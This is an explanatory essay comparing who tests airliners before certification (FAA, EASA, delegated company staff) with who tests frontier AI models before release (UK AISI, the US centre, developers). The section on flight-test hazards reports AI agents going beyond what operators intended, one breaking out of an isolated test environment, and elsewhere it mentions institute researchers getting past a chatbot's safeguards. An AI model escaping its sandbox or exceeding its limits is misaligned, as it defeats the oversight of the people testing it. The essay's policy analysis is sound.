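# Government test pilots, delegated company staff and AI institutes: who tests an airliner or an AI model before release

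## Who tests an airliner and who tests an AI model

An airliner cannot enter ordinary service until a government regulator has approved its design. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Both employ test pilots who fly some of the approval tests, while the manufacturer does much of the other work under supervision. No regulator in Britain or the United States issues an equivalent approval for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The companies that build these models do most of the testing before release, known as pre-deployment evaluation, and government teams in the two countries do some more when a company agrees to it.

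### Test, finding and release

A regulator approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. The FAA's manual *Type Certification* (2005) defines it as a design approval that the agency issues when the company applying demonstrates that a product complies with the applicable regulations. The approved design includes the drawings, materials and manufacturing processes. A type certificate alone does not authorize an aircraft to fly. *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), provides separately for production approvals and for the document certifying that a particular aircraft conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation.

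The eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* requires the applicant to show that the aircraft meets the requirements in force on the date of application and any special conditions the FAA prescribes. Most of the standard is therefore written before anyone runs a test.

The applicant writes a test plan with a step-by-step procedure and pass/fail criteria, and the FAA approves it. An inspector then checks that the test article matches the drawings, and an FAA-authorised witness signs a record that the testers followed the plan. Showing that the resulting data prove compliance is a separate step. The FAA manual gives the example of a manufacturer that takes a part from one certificated helicopter and puts it in a new one. The old test data remain valid, but the manufacturer has to argue again that they prove compliance in the new helicopter, and they may not be enough.

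Once the applicant has made its case, someone must accept or reject it. A finding of compliance is the official decision that a design meets a particular rule. Release is the final step. According to the FAA's *Type Certification* (2023), the current edition of the manual, applicants are entitled to a certificate after they have shown compliance and the FAA has found that the design complies and has no unsafe features.

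The statement "the FAA found compliance" can be true even if no civil servant looked at the evidence. The FAA delegates authority to private people and companies to make findings on its behalf, and in the 2005 edition of the manual it conceded that this often makes talk of FAA duties ambiguous. Where the manual describes an FAA engineer or test pilot doing something, an authorised designee may do it instead, unless the text rules that out. A designee may well work for the manufacturer. In the 2023 edition, the FAA reserves the authority to review any of the applicant's data at any time, but accepts that it may choose to review none of a given set.

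### Four arrangements

The company applying for an airliner's certification normally flies the flight tests first and reports its results to the FAA, which chooses a sample for its own pilots to check. The agency then issues a Type Inspection Authorization (TIA), which allows official certification tests to begin and lists what they must cover. The current manual also lets FAA pilots fly some tests jointly with the company from the start.

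In other cases, company staff make the finding with the regulator's authority. In the United States, they do this mainly under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets a unit inside a company perform certification functions for the FAA. The FAA's *Delegated Organizations* explains that a company with an ODA typically does for itself what it would normally ask the agency to do. The eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* bars the employees who make the findings, called unit members, from issuing a certificate until the FAA has made any findings it has reserved for itself. It also allows the FAA to suspend or end an ODA for any reason. EASA instead grants a company a Design Organisation Approval, which lets EASA rely to a set degree on the company's own compliance declarations. EASA then chooses which evidence to check itself based on risk, a choice it calls its level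 of involvement.

A government institute may test AI models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department's testing centre, housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate their models before public release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), likewise has no regulatory power, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

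A developer can also test its own product and decide alone whether to release it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, but withheld it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI had access to the model and released its findings six days after the announcement, but Anthropic made the decision, and UK AISI could not have blocked a release.

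| Arrangement | Who runs the test | Who makes the finding | Against what standard | Who can stop release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's own test | FAA pilots and engineers, usually after the applicant's tests | The FAA | Published airworthiness rules and any special conditions | The FAA, by withholding the type certificate |
| Delegated finding | Usually the applicant | A unit member acting for the FAA | The same rules and conditions | The FAA, through the findings it reserves and its control of the ODA |
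| Institute test by agreement | UK AISI or the US centre | Nobody, officially; the institute reports results | No agreed pass mark | The developer |
| Developer's own test | The developer | The developer | Its own policies | The developer |

A single airliner goes through both aviation arrangements, because the FAA does some tests itself and delegates other findings on the same project to company staff. A frontier model can also go through both AI arrangements.

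### How delegation grew

Delegation began in 1927, when the government appointed fifty doctors as aviation medical examiners, according to the FAA's chronology of the system. In 1940 it appointed the first private engineers, manufacturing inspectors and pilot examiners. These appointments all went to individuals, but in 1956 the first manufacturer received authority as an organisation, under a scheme for small aeroplanes, engines and propellers. Similar schemes followed for firms that modify aircraft (1965) and firms that repair them (1978).

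For each extension, the FAA argued much the same thing, that industry was growing faster than the agency and private designees could give quicker service at lower public cost. It also argued that safety would improve because its own staff could focus on more important matters. But at a hearing in 1973, Representative Jack Brooks complained that "the regulated are regulating themselves". The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, answered that the problems his board had seen were isolated and generally came from how people carried out the programme rather than from its concept.

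*FAA Needs to Strengthen the Management of Its Designee Programs* (Government Accountability Office, 2004) reports that by October 2004 the FAA was delegating the vast majority of its safety certification work to about 13,600 people and organisations in 18 programmes. That figure includes the doctors who check that pilots are fit to fly, so it is not a count of people who assess aircraft designs.

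A year later, the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) combined the separate schemes for organisations into one. The rule widened the range of functions the FAA could delegate and no longer required an organisation to hold an FAA certificate already, so a firm of consulting engineers could qualify. Of 36 commenters on the proposal, eleven generally supported it, including the aircraft maker Gulfstream, and fourteen opposed it, including United Airlines and two unions that represent FAA employees. More than one objector thought the agency should hire inspectors instead. The FAA replied that delegated organisations produced approvals equal in quality to its own, though it was assessing a system it was about to expand. The older schemes for organisations ended in 2009, when the first ODAs replaced them.

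The FAA also denied in the rule that it was introducing any kind of self-certification. It argued that designees performing a delegated function represent the FAA's Administrator and are legally distinct from the company that employs them, and that the Administrator can withdraw their authority at any time. This seems right as a statement of law, but it answers Brooks only in part, because the same person still draws a salary from the applicant and works in its building. The regulations address this by requiring the company to ensure that no conflicting duties or other interference affect a unit member's official work. Whether the company does so is a question of fact, which became urgent after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office* records that the agency set up a central office to oversee ODAs in 2019, as a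 2018 law required.

### Two institutes and their changing names

Government AI testers have a much shorter history. According to The Star, the British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak announced the institute that November at an international summit at Bletchley Park. It began as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. Its roughly 100 staff concentrate on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. Sunak argued for it by saying that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework". UK AISI can test a company's model, but a poor result does not oblige the company to do anything.

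The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the same summit. EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute* dates the institute's first formal agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. The institute has since changed its name twice. In the first change, in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its purpose. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that CAISI would keep evaluating safety and vulnerabilities but pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI, in support of the administration's light-touch approach to regulation.

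The second change was mostly in vocabulary. At the end of September 2026, President Trump said he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence" and backed industry self-regulation, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026). The federal government had adopted the term by mid-November, though Terrill (2026) found in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts thought it more aspirational than accurate. CAISI was therefore renamed CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

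NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's present duties. The centre is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It is also to assess foreign systems and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. The list does not include approving models for release. The FAA, by contrast, ran its type certification programme to determine compliance with minimum safety standards, and its tests helped it make that decision.

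### Tests without a pass mark

Even if UK AISI gained the authority to forbid a release, it would still lack an agreed rule for when to use it. This makes the aviation comparison imperfect in a more fundamental way than the difference in legal powers.

AI testers mostly measure what a model can do without restrictions and how well its safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests. In the spring of 2026, UK AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had become much quicker at completing a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. The institute's researchers test safeguards by trying to get past them. They needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, and The Star reports that they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested.

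It is unclear what would count as failing a safeguard test. If any major gap did, every leading model that UK AISI has tested would have failed. Tolerating some gaps would require a standard for how many hours a safeguard should hold out and against how skilled an attacker, and no such standard has been agreed. In practice, the institute sends its results to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. That can make a model safer, but it is closer to debugging than to a finding of compliance. Capability scores are even harder to classify as passes or failures, because the skill that lets a model break into a network also helps people defend it.

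Even the methods of measurement are unsettled. NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating "uplift", the extra ability a person gains by using a model. Agreeing on how to measure uplift would not settle how much is too much. The US government has a classified threshold for advanced cyber capability under Executive Order 14409, but it is used to identify which models the order covers.

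Certifying an airliner also takes judgement, despite aviation's written rules. Flight tests rely partly on the pilot's qualitative opinion of the aircraft, and the requirement to find that a design has no unsafe feature is very open-ended. An institute asked to decide whether a model was safe enough would face a similar problem. In aviation, though, this judgement is added to a long list of specific requirements, and an official has to reach a decision at the end.

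The two kinds of tester also see different things. An applicant must give the FAA its design data and allow any inspection or test needed to determine compliance, whereas UK AISI's researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained. Before an official flight test, inspectors confirm that the aircraft conforms to the design submitted for approval. NIST notes that developers frequently give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. This makes sense for measuring capability, since a refusal would hide what the model can do, but it also means that the tested model may differ by design from the one the public will use.

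## The legal right to test and the power to refuse release

An aviation regulator can insist on testing an aircraft because the manufacturer needs its certificate. If a company refused to let the FAA test its prototype, no American airline could put the aircraft into service. Governments have no comparable power over AI developers. British and American officials see models before release because developers have agreed to show them, and in September 2026 a request from the White House was enough to interrupt the British arrangement. The European Union has stronger legal powers than either country, but it does not require developers to get approval before they release a model.

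### What an aircraft manufacturer must allow

Section 21.33 of the FAA's certification rules requires every applicant to let the agency make any inspection, and any flight or ground test, necessary to determine compliance. The only limit is that the test must serve that purpose, which probably excludes very little because an airliner has to meet so many requirements.

Before the FAA tests an aircraft, the applicant must itself run all the inspections and tests needed to determine compliance, and check that the materials, parts and manufacturing processes match the design. After that, it may not change the aircraft before presenting it for test unless the FAA agrees. Without this freeze, a manufacturer could keep adjusting its prototype and leave the agency with results for an earlier version. NIST's account of the American agreements with AI developers includes no comparable freeze on a model.

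Section 21.35 adds conditions for flight tests. The applicant must first show that the aircraft meets the structural requirements, complete the ground tests and send the FAA a report of its own test flights. For an airliner, the applicant's test pilot must sign that report. The applicant must then make every flight test the FAA finds necessary, some to determine compliance and others to give reasonable assurance that the aircraft and its equipment are reliable. The reliability tests take at least 150 hours of flying, or 300 if the turbine engines are of a type new to certificated aircraft. The applicant must also supply a qualified pilot and report how it calibrated its test instruments, and the FAA may fly its own tests to check the calibration report.

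The applicant must also provide for the crew to escape and use parachutes. It must stop the official flight tests if its own pilot cannot or will not fly one of them, or if the aircraft fails to meet a requirement in a way that would make further testing unduly hazardous. It can resume testing once it has shown that it has corrected the problem.

Testing AI can itself be hazardous. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by Britain's AI minister, describes several incidents in summer 2026 in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. One agent broke out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. All the incidents arose in testing or development, one of them at UK AISI itself. A power to refuse release would not have prevented any of them, because they happened before anyone had asked for approval to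 release.

The European rules are similar to the American ones. Under points 21.A.33 and 21.A.35 of Part 21, the EU's aircraft certification regulation, an applicant must let EASA review any data about how it demonstrates compliance and witness or carry out any of the tests. The applicant must also conduct the flight tests EASA finds necessary.

Neither regulator needs to fine an applicant that refuses a test. Under section 44704 of Title 49 of the US Code, the FAA must issue a type certificate when it finds that the aircraft is properly designed and meets the standards. If the applicant blocks a necessary test, the FAA cannot make that finding and the application stalls. The agency does not have to prove that the aircraft is dangerous or persuade a court to ban it, but it cannot withhold the certificate for reasons of its own once the applicant has met the conditions.

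This power also applies to foreign manufacturers. An Airbus needs American approval to enter service with an American airline, and a Boeing needs European approval to enter service with a European one. The FAA has a separate procedure for imported designs, in which it can rely on the exporting country's certification instead of repeating every test.

### The American agreements

The US government's access to unreleased models depends on memoranda of understanding, which normally record the parties' intentions and give neither side much it could enforce. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024. The US AI Safety Institute said at the time that the agreements would give it access to major new models before and after public release.

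When the institute, by then renamed CAISI, added three more developers in May 2026, it also renegotiated the older agreements. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said that the 2024 partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". According to NIST, the new terms reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. They also allow joint research, testing in classified environments and participation by staff from other agencies. NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary, and it lists no penalty for a company that withholds a model from testing or ignores a bad result.

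### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that made pre-release access more formal. He had nearly signed a stricter draft. LaCasse, in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, reports that the draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, and that Trump rejected it on 21 May after speaking to David Sacks, his former AI adviser, who favoured light regulation. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted tighter restrictions because foreign adversaries might turn the strongest models into weapons. The signed order was close to the position of a third group in the administration, which wanted companies to voluntarily give the government access to models before release.

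The order directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework, which Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* describes in three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model, which depends on a classified test of cyber ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together.

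The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply. The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, who receive it early to strengthen their defences, and the public may have to wait longer. Officials could therefore see a model well over a month before ordinary users, or only briefly before a select group of companies. The order has no provision for what should happen if officials find something alarming in that time.

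Section 3(c) of the order, as quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray, provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot interpret the order as giving them that power, but Congress could still pass a licensing law, or a president could sign a different order.

Ropes & Gray doubts that the framework will stay as voluntary as it looks, because if most developers take part, any that stay out may face informal pressure and damage to their reputation. It also warns that a developer may not know in advance whether its model crosses the threshold, because the criteria are classified. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the order "gets the balance right".

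Signs of informal pressure appeared within weeks. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that the administration had begun deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that it does not provide approvals for AI releases. Both accounts could be accurate, since a government can pressure a company over who gets a model without formally approving or refusing anything, though the difference may matter little to the company.

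The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News. Outsiders could read the order, but not the terms on which companies were being asked to cooperate. By contrast, anyone can look up what the FAA may demand of an aircraft manufacturer.

### British access by consent

Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, said in 2024 that the Bletchley Park summit had produced an agreement that developers would submit new models to Britain's AI institute. Computer Weekly reported that his committee was concerned about claims that the institute had been unable to get some models before release. The committee wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models, as quoted in Professional Security's *MPs on AI*.

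The next government went further, agreeing that AI needed its own legislation and promising to consult on a law covering the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* records that the government also said it would put the institute on a statutory footing. But Parliament could write the institute's existence and duties into law without giving it any right of access to a company's model, and such a law would do little about the problem that Clark's committee had raised.

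Britain still has no law giving UK AISI a right of access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the institute relies on developers' goodwill. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release evaluations, so voluntary access has produced results. But this access depends on developers remaining willing and on no one with more influence asking them to stop.

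### The interruption of autumn 2026

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Kelly wrote that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

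The three new models were already public when the story appeared, so UK AISI could presumably have used them like any other customer. But it would have lost the chance to report problems before release, and any special access developers give testers, such as versions with weaker safeguards.

American officials gave two reasons. The first, which an official told Politico, as Kelly reports, was that the developers were American and the administration had followed the same policy for each new frontier model. The second was that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. This security argument has some force, because a model that is good at finding software flaws endangers any network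 that has not yet fixed them, and a government might reasonably want to start its own repairs before more people have the model. The argument is weaker here because the new models were already on general release.

The claim about existing policy is harder to assess. Kelly notes that UK AISI had usually tested models before release, but that would fit the policy if American testers had always gone first. If they had, it is unclear why the White House needed to ask in September. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had replied to Kelly's questions when he published.

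On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. Developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) summarises the Telegraph's account, which says Britain regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes. Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, while the other reports say it asked them to. He adds that Anthropic had restricted access to another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, as a result.

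The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". It did not mention that access had stopped.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is exactly the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The interruption may have lasted longer, because the White House must have made its request before Politico heard of it.

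Executive Order 14409 gave the White House no power to forbid sharing, and the official whom Politico quoted cited policy rather than law. The companies went along anyway, so whether the White House asked or ordered matters less than it seems. Britain had agreements with the developers, but the US government, which ended Britain's access and then restored it, was not a party to them.

Suppose the White House had instead asked Boeing to keep a new airliner from EASA until the FAA had finished with it. Boeing might have agreed, but it could not have delivered the aircraft to European airlines while it waited, so it would have had a commercial reason to argue with the White House. EASA would not have had to do anything to protect its right to test the aircraft. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, lost no British sales by withholding models from UK AISI. This seems to me the most important practical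 difference between a right to test and an agreement to be tested.

### Proposals for a British law

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the problem in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models and the lack of powers to restrict or halt their deployment. The committee is right to list these two separately, because a law could easily grant the first without the second. UK AISI would then be guaranteed access to each model but have no way to act on what it found. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when official and company assessments of safety differ.

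The first gap listed is the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds, which limits the institute's tests today because they have no pass mark. The committee wants a government that answers to Parliament to decide what risk is acceptable. It also wants developers to produce safety evidence before release and proposes a statutory duty on them to prevent harm. It concedes that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, and proposes an international convention alongside domestic law.

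By then the government had proposed a narrower change. On 19 October it tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to strengthen the defences of essential services such as health, energy and transport. Accounts of its plans differ widely. Butcher, following the Telegraph, had expected amendments that would make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. Smith (2026), in a critical article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes much broader powers that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems or require them to run tests, and impose sanctions on those that did not comply.

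Smith's explanation of the clause suggests that the power would depend on who uses a model. An AI developer would come within the bill as a critical supplier, because an energy company or a data centre used its model. On that reading, a developer could release a model to the public without British approval. A week earlier, the Cabinet Office had similarly described its aim as protecting hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks, including systems that evade human oversight. A month after the government tabled the clause, the Commons committee still listed access and the power to halt deployment among the gaps.

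A power of this kind could still cover many developers of the most capable general-purpose models, because those models are likely to be used in some essential service. But the service would normally adopt a model after its release, when an official test could no longer prevent the first harm. The power is closer to inspecting an airliner already in use than to type certification.

### The case against acting alone

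On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, explained why the government objected to going further. He told the BBC that a legal step "would be counterproductive" if it made Britain lose access to frontier models (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He argued that no single country could solve the problem by passing a law, because the leading models come first from the United States and some time later from China. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as legislating and watching the risks disappear. He also rejected mandatory outside testing before release, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).

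Reynolds was talking about Britain's access to models as a customer, not UK AISI's access as a tester. A law might increase the institute's access while reducing customers' access. If Parliament made testing a condition of release in Britain, developers would have to choose between cooperating and not releasing there. Airliner manufacturers face the same choice and almost always cooperate, but they have few large markets and each sale is worth a great deal. An AI developer might instead delay its release in Britain.

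Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. She blames regulatory friction. The figures lend Reynolds some support, since the EU has the stricter AI law and the higher rate. But the rates differ by only four percentage points, and Britain's was 7% without any law on frontier models. Neither figure shows what would happen if a government required testing before release, because neither Britain nor the EU does.

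The September interruption also showed that Britain could lose its testers' access even without passing a law. Reynolds's argument is a reason not to provoke the developers, but avoiding provocation would not protect UK AISI if the White House made the same request again. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should depend less on early access, for instance by helping private British testing firms become trusted providers and by doing more research on how to verify claims about AI systems. This would keep the institute useful during another interruption, but it would not let anyone examine a new model before its release.

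International agreement would answer Reynolds's objection more directly, because developers could not avoid a rule that all the large markets shared. Butcher reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to pursue common safety standards. The obvious obstacle is the American government, because Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. Aviation regulators can rely on each other's certificates because they all issue them, but there is currently no American approval of AI models for Britain to accept.

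### Powers to stop a release

The EU has gone further than Britain or the United States. Article 92 of its AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model if the provider's documents are not enough to show that it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. The Commission can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can then request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

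A provider that denies access or does not carry out the requested measures risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the timetable the EU adopted with the Act in 2024, these powers apply from 2 August 2026.

On paper, this supplies much of what the Commons committee found missing in Britain. The Commission does not depend on a developer's goodwill, and a request from the White House would not excuse a company from the fine. Cooley notes that the Act's criteria for classifying risk are public, unlike the American threshold. Unlike type certification, which keeps an airliner out of service until officials approve it, the Act lets a provider release a model without waiting for the Commission to find that it has met its obligations. The model then stays on sale unless officials act.

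In the United States, Anthropic had been circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, and Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough".

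Requiring a court's agreement would make it harder for a government to block a model just to punish a company it disliked or to favour a rival. The standard of proof is a bigger problem than the court's role. The FAA can withhold a certificate because an applicant has not shown that a design is safe. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, even though the developer would understand the model much better than they did.

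## Choosing which tests the government does itself

The FAA may run any test it needs to determine compliance, but it lacks the staff to run most of them. According to its certification manual, heavy workloads limit the agency to "a small fraction of the whole" of certification work. EASA has the same problem, so both regulators use the applicant's plan to decide early in each project which findings and tests to keep for themselves. Government AI testers also have to choose, but only among the models that developers offer them.

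### What the FAA keeps

Every applicant for a type certificate must send the FAA a certification plan and keep it up to date. The plan describes the design, lists the regulations the applicant thinks apply, and explains how the applicant will show compliance, whether by ground test, flight test, analysis or similarity to an earlier design. It also names the individual designees the applicant wants to use and whether each will approve data or only recommend approval. On a complex project the applicant will not know all of this at the start, so the FAA can accept an incomplete plan, but the applicant must finish it before the testing phase. The FAA tells its staff to reject an application if the plan suggests that the company has not grasped the size of the project.

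The FAA's project team then decides where its attention would do the most good. It always keeps some work, such as writing special conditions and deciding whether a design that does not literally meet a rule is equally safe, along with compliance findings that are unusual or that the agency typically reserves. The team must also identify other findings that are critical to safety. It considers their safety impact, the complexity of the requirement or of the method for showing compliance, and its confidence in the applicant and the designees.

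The team should treat all other findings as acceptable for delegation, so it needs a reason only for those it keeps. It will accept some delegated findings without review. It may review others, from a cursory look at what the designee submitted to a complete evaluation of the designee's methods. A designee can still recommend that the FAA approve the data for a finding it has retained, but the FAA has to make the finding.

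The FAA tells the applicant which findings it has retained, but its staff should not reveal which delegated findings they plan to review. The manual treats this as internal resource planning. The secrecy probably also helps keep designees careful, since they do not know which of their findings will be reviewed.

These plans can change during a project. If the FAA discovers deficiencies in some findings, it may start reviewing others that it had meant to accept unread. Before taking a larger part in a delegated finding, the team should ask what its involvement would add, which is usually more when the designee is inexperienced. But staff should plan any review done mainly for oversight so that it does not delay the project, and this requirement makes it harder to step in late. Findings can also move from the FAA to the company, as happened on the 737 MAX. The manual suggests that such a move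 can be legitimate, for example, once people have some experience with a new standard, because the FAA avoids fully delegating findings under it until then.

### EASA's risk classes

EASA considers similar factors but combines them using a published method. Rule 21.B.100, reproduced in EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications*, requires the agency to assess how likely a failure to comply is to go unnoticed and how much harm it could do.

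The applicant divides its certification programme into groups of related tests and data, called compliance demonstration items, and proposes how much of each EASA should check. EASA reviews the proposal and decides. In guidance from when the method was introduced, EASA (2019) placed this decision in the second of a project's four phases, after the agency's experts had studied the design and before the applicant demonstrated compliance.

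To estimate the likelihood of a missed non-compliance, EASA looks at three things:

- **Novelty.** An item is either novel or not. A technology that competitors have used for years still counts as novel for a company using it for the first time. A new way of showing compliance can also make an item novel, for example when a company replaces a test with a simulation.
- **Complexity.** This is also a yes-or-no question, and it covers the demonstration as well as the design. A simple part may count as complex if the requirement calls for subjective judgement or the test results need a lot of interpretation.
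- **The design organisation's record.** EASA rates this as high, medium, or low or unknown, using audits, earlier projects and the early stages of the current one. It shares the data with the company.

EASA sets out the combinations in a table, but they can be worked out by adding levels. The likelihood starts at "very low" and can rise to "low", "medium" and then "high", the maximum. Novelty and complexity each raise it by one level. A medium record also raises it by one level, and a low or unknown record raises it by two.

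The next step is to decide whether a non-compliance would be critical. A non-compliance is critical if, for example, the item involves a system whose failure could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, or if the item appreciably affects the pilots' displays, controls or alerts. For a critical item, the four levels of likelihood correspond to risk classes 1 to 4. A non-critical item is placed one class lower, but never below class 1.

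EASA does not verify the applicant's work on a class 1 item. For class 2, it typically reviews a small portion of the data and attends few tests or none. For class 3, it reviews a large amount of data and takes part in some tests, and for class 4, it takes part in many tests and interprets the results in detail. EASA is involved in a few matters whatever the class, including the parts of a new flight manual that need its approval and the aircraft's airworthiness limitations.

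### Two worked examples

Suppose a manufacturer adds a new function to an airliner's fly-by-wire controls, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. The function moves those surfaces to reduce the load on the wings in a gust. EASA (2024), a memorandum of examples for each technical field, lists a new means of load alleviation as possibly novel and load alleviation functions as complex. It also treats the consequences of non-compliance in fly-by-wire systems as severe.

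The second item is a new cabin layout, using seats that the company has often installed on the same type of aircraft. It is neither novel nor complex, but it is critical, because the memorandum's examples of critical conditions include seats that fail in a crash and layouts that significantly delay an evacuation. For both items, the company has a high rating in the relevant field.

| Input or result | New flight-control function | New layout with familiar seats |
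|---|---|---|
| Novel? | Yes | No |
| Complex? | Yes | No |
| Company's record | High | High |
| Likelihood of a missed non-compliance | Medium | Very low |
| Severity | Critical | Critical |
| **Risk class** | **3** | **1** |
| Class if the record were medium | 4 | 2 |
| Class if the record were low or unknown | 4 | 3 |

For the flight-control function, EASA's specialists might review the main safety analyses and witness a few selected tests, and its flight crew would fly an agreed subset of the planned test points. If the company had a medium record, the specialists would witness most of the certification tests. A mistake in the seating demonstration could kill people, but EASA would not normally check the demonstration, because the method treats a mistake by this company as very unlikely.

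The seating example assumes that the new layout is a major change. A minor change has, by definition, no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and an approved design organisation usually doesn't need EASA's approval for one. When a minor change does need official approval, the regulator assesses the project as a whole. Britain's version of the guidance, the UK CAA's *AMC No 1 to 21.B.100(b) Level of involvement (LoI)*, has a simpler table for these cases that puts every critical change in class C, whatever the company's experience. EASA's main table gives much more weight to a company's good record.

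The main table never puts a company with a high rating in class 4, however novel, complex and critical the item is. EASA treats the result as a rough guide and can raise or lower a class if it records its reasons. EASA's *Criteria for the determination of the Agency's level of involvement* explains that the agency left out weighting factors for novelty and complexity to keep the process simple, so a radically new wing and a slightly unfamiliar material both count as one step of novelty.

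A more serious weakness is that the applicant proposes the labels. If it presents a new and complex function as a small extension of an old one, and EASA accepts this, the function could end up two classes too low. EASA has some protection against this. The applicant must report difficulties that might affect the risk, and EASA must revise its involvement if new information changes the risk appreciably. EASA can also review any compliance data regardless of class, and sample project files when it audits the applicant.

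### How a model becomes "covered"

The American framework for AI models also begins by sorting them into categories, but its benchmark measures only cyber ability. Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop this classified benchmark. The Pentagon acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks. The NSA's director consults other agencies and decides whether a model counts as a covered frontier model.

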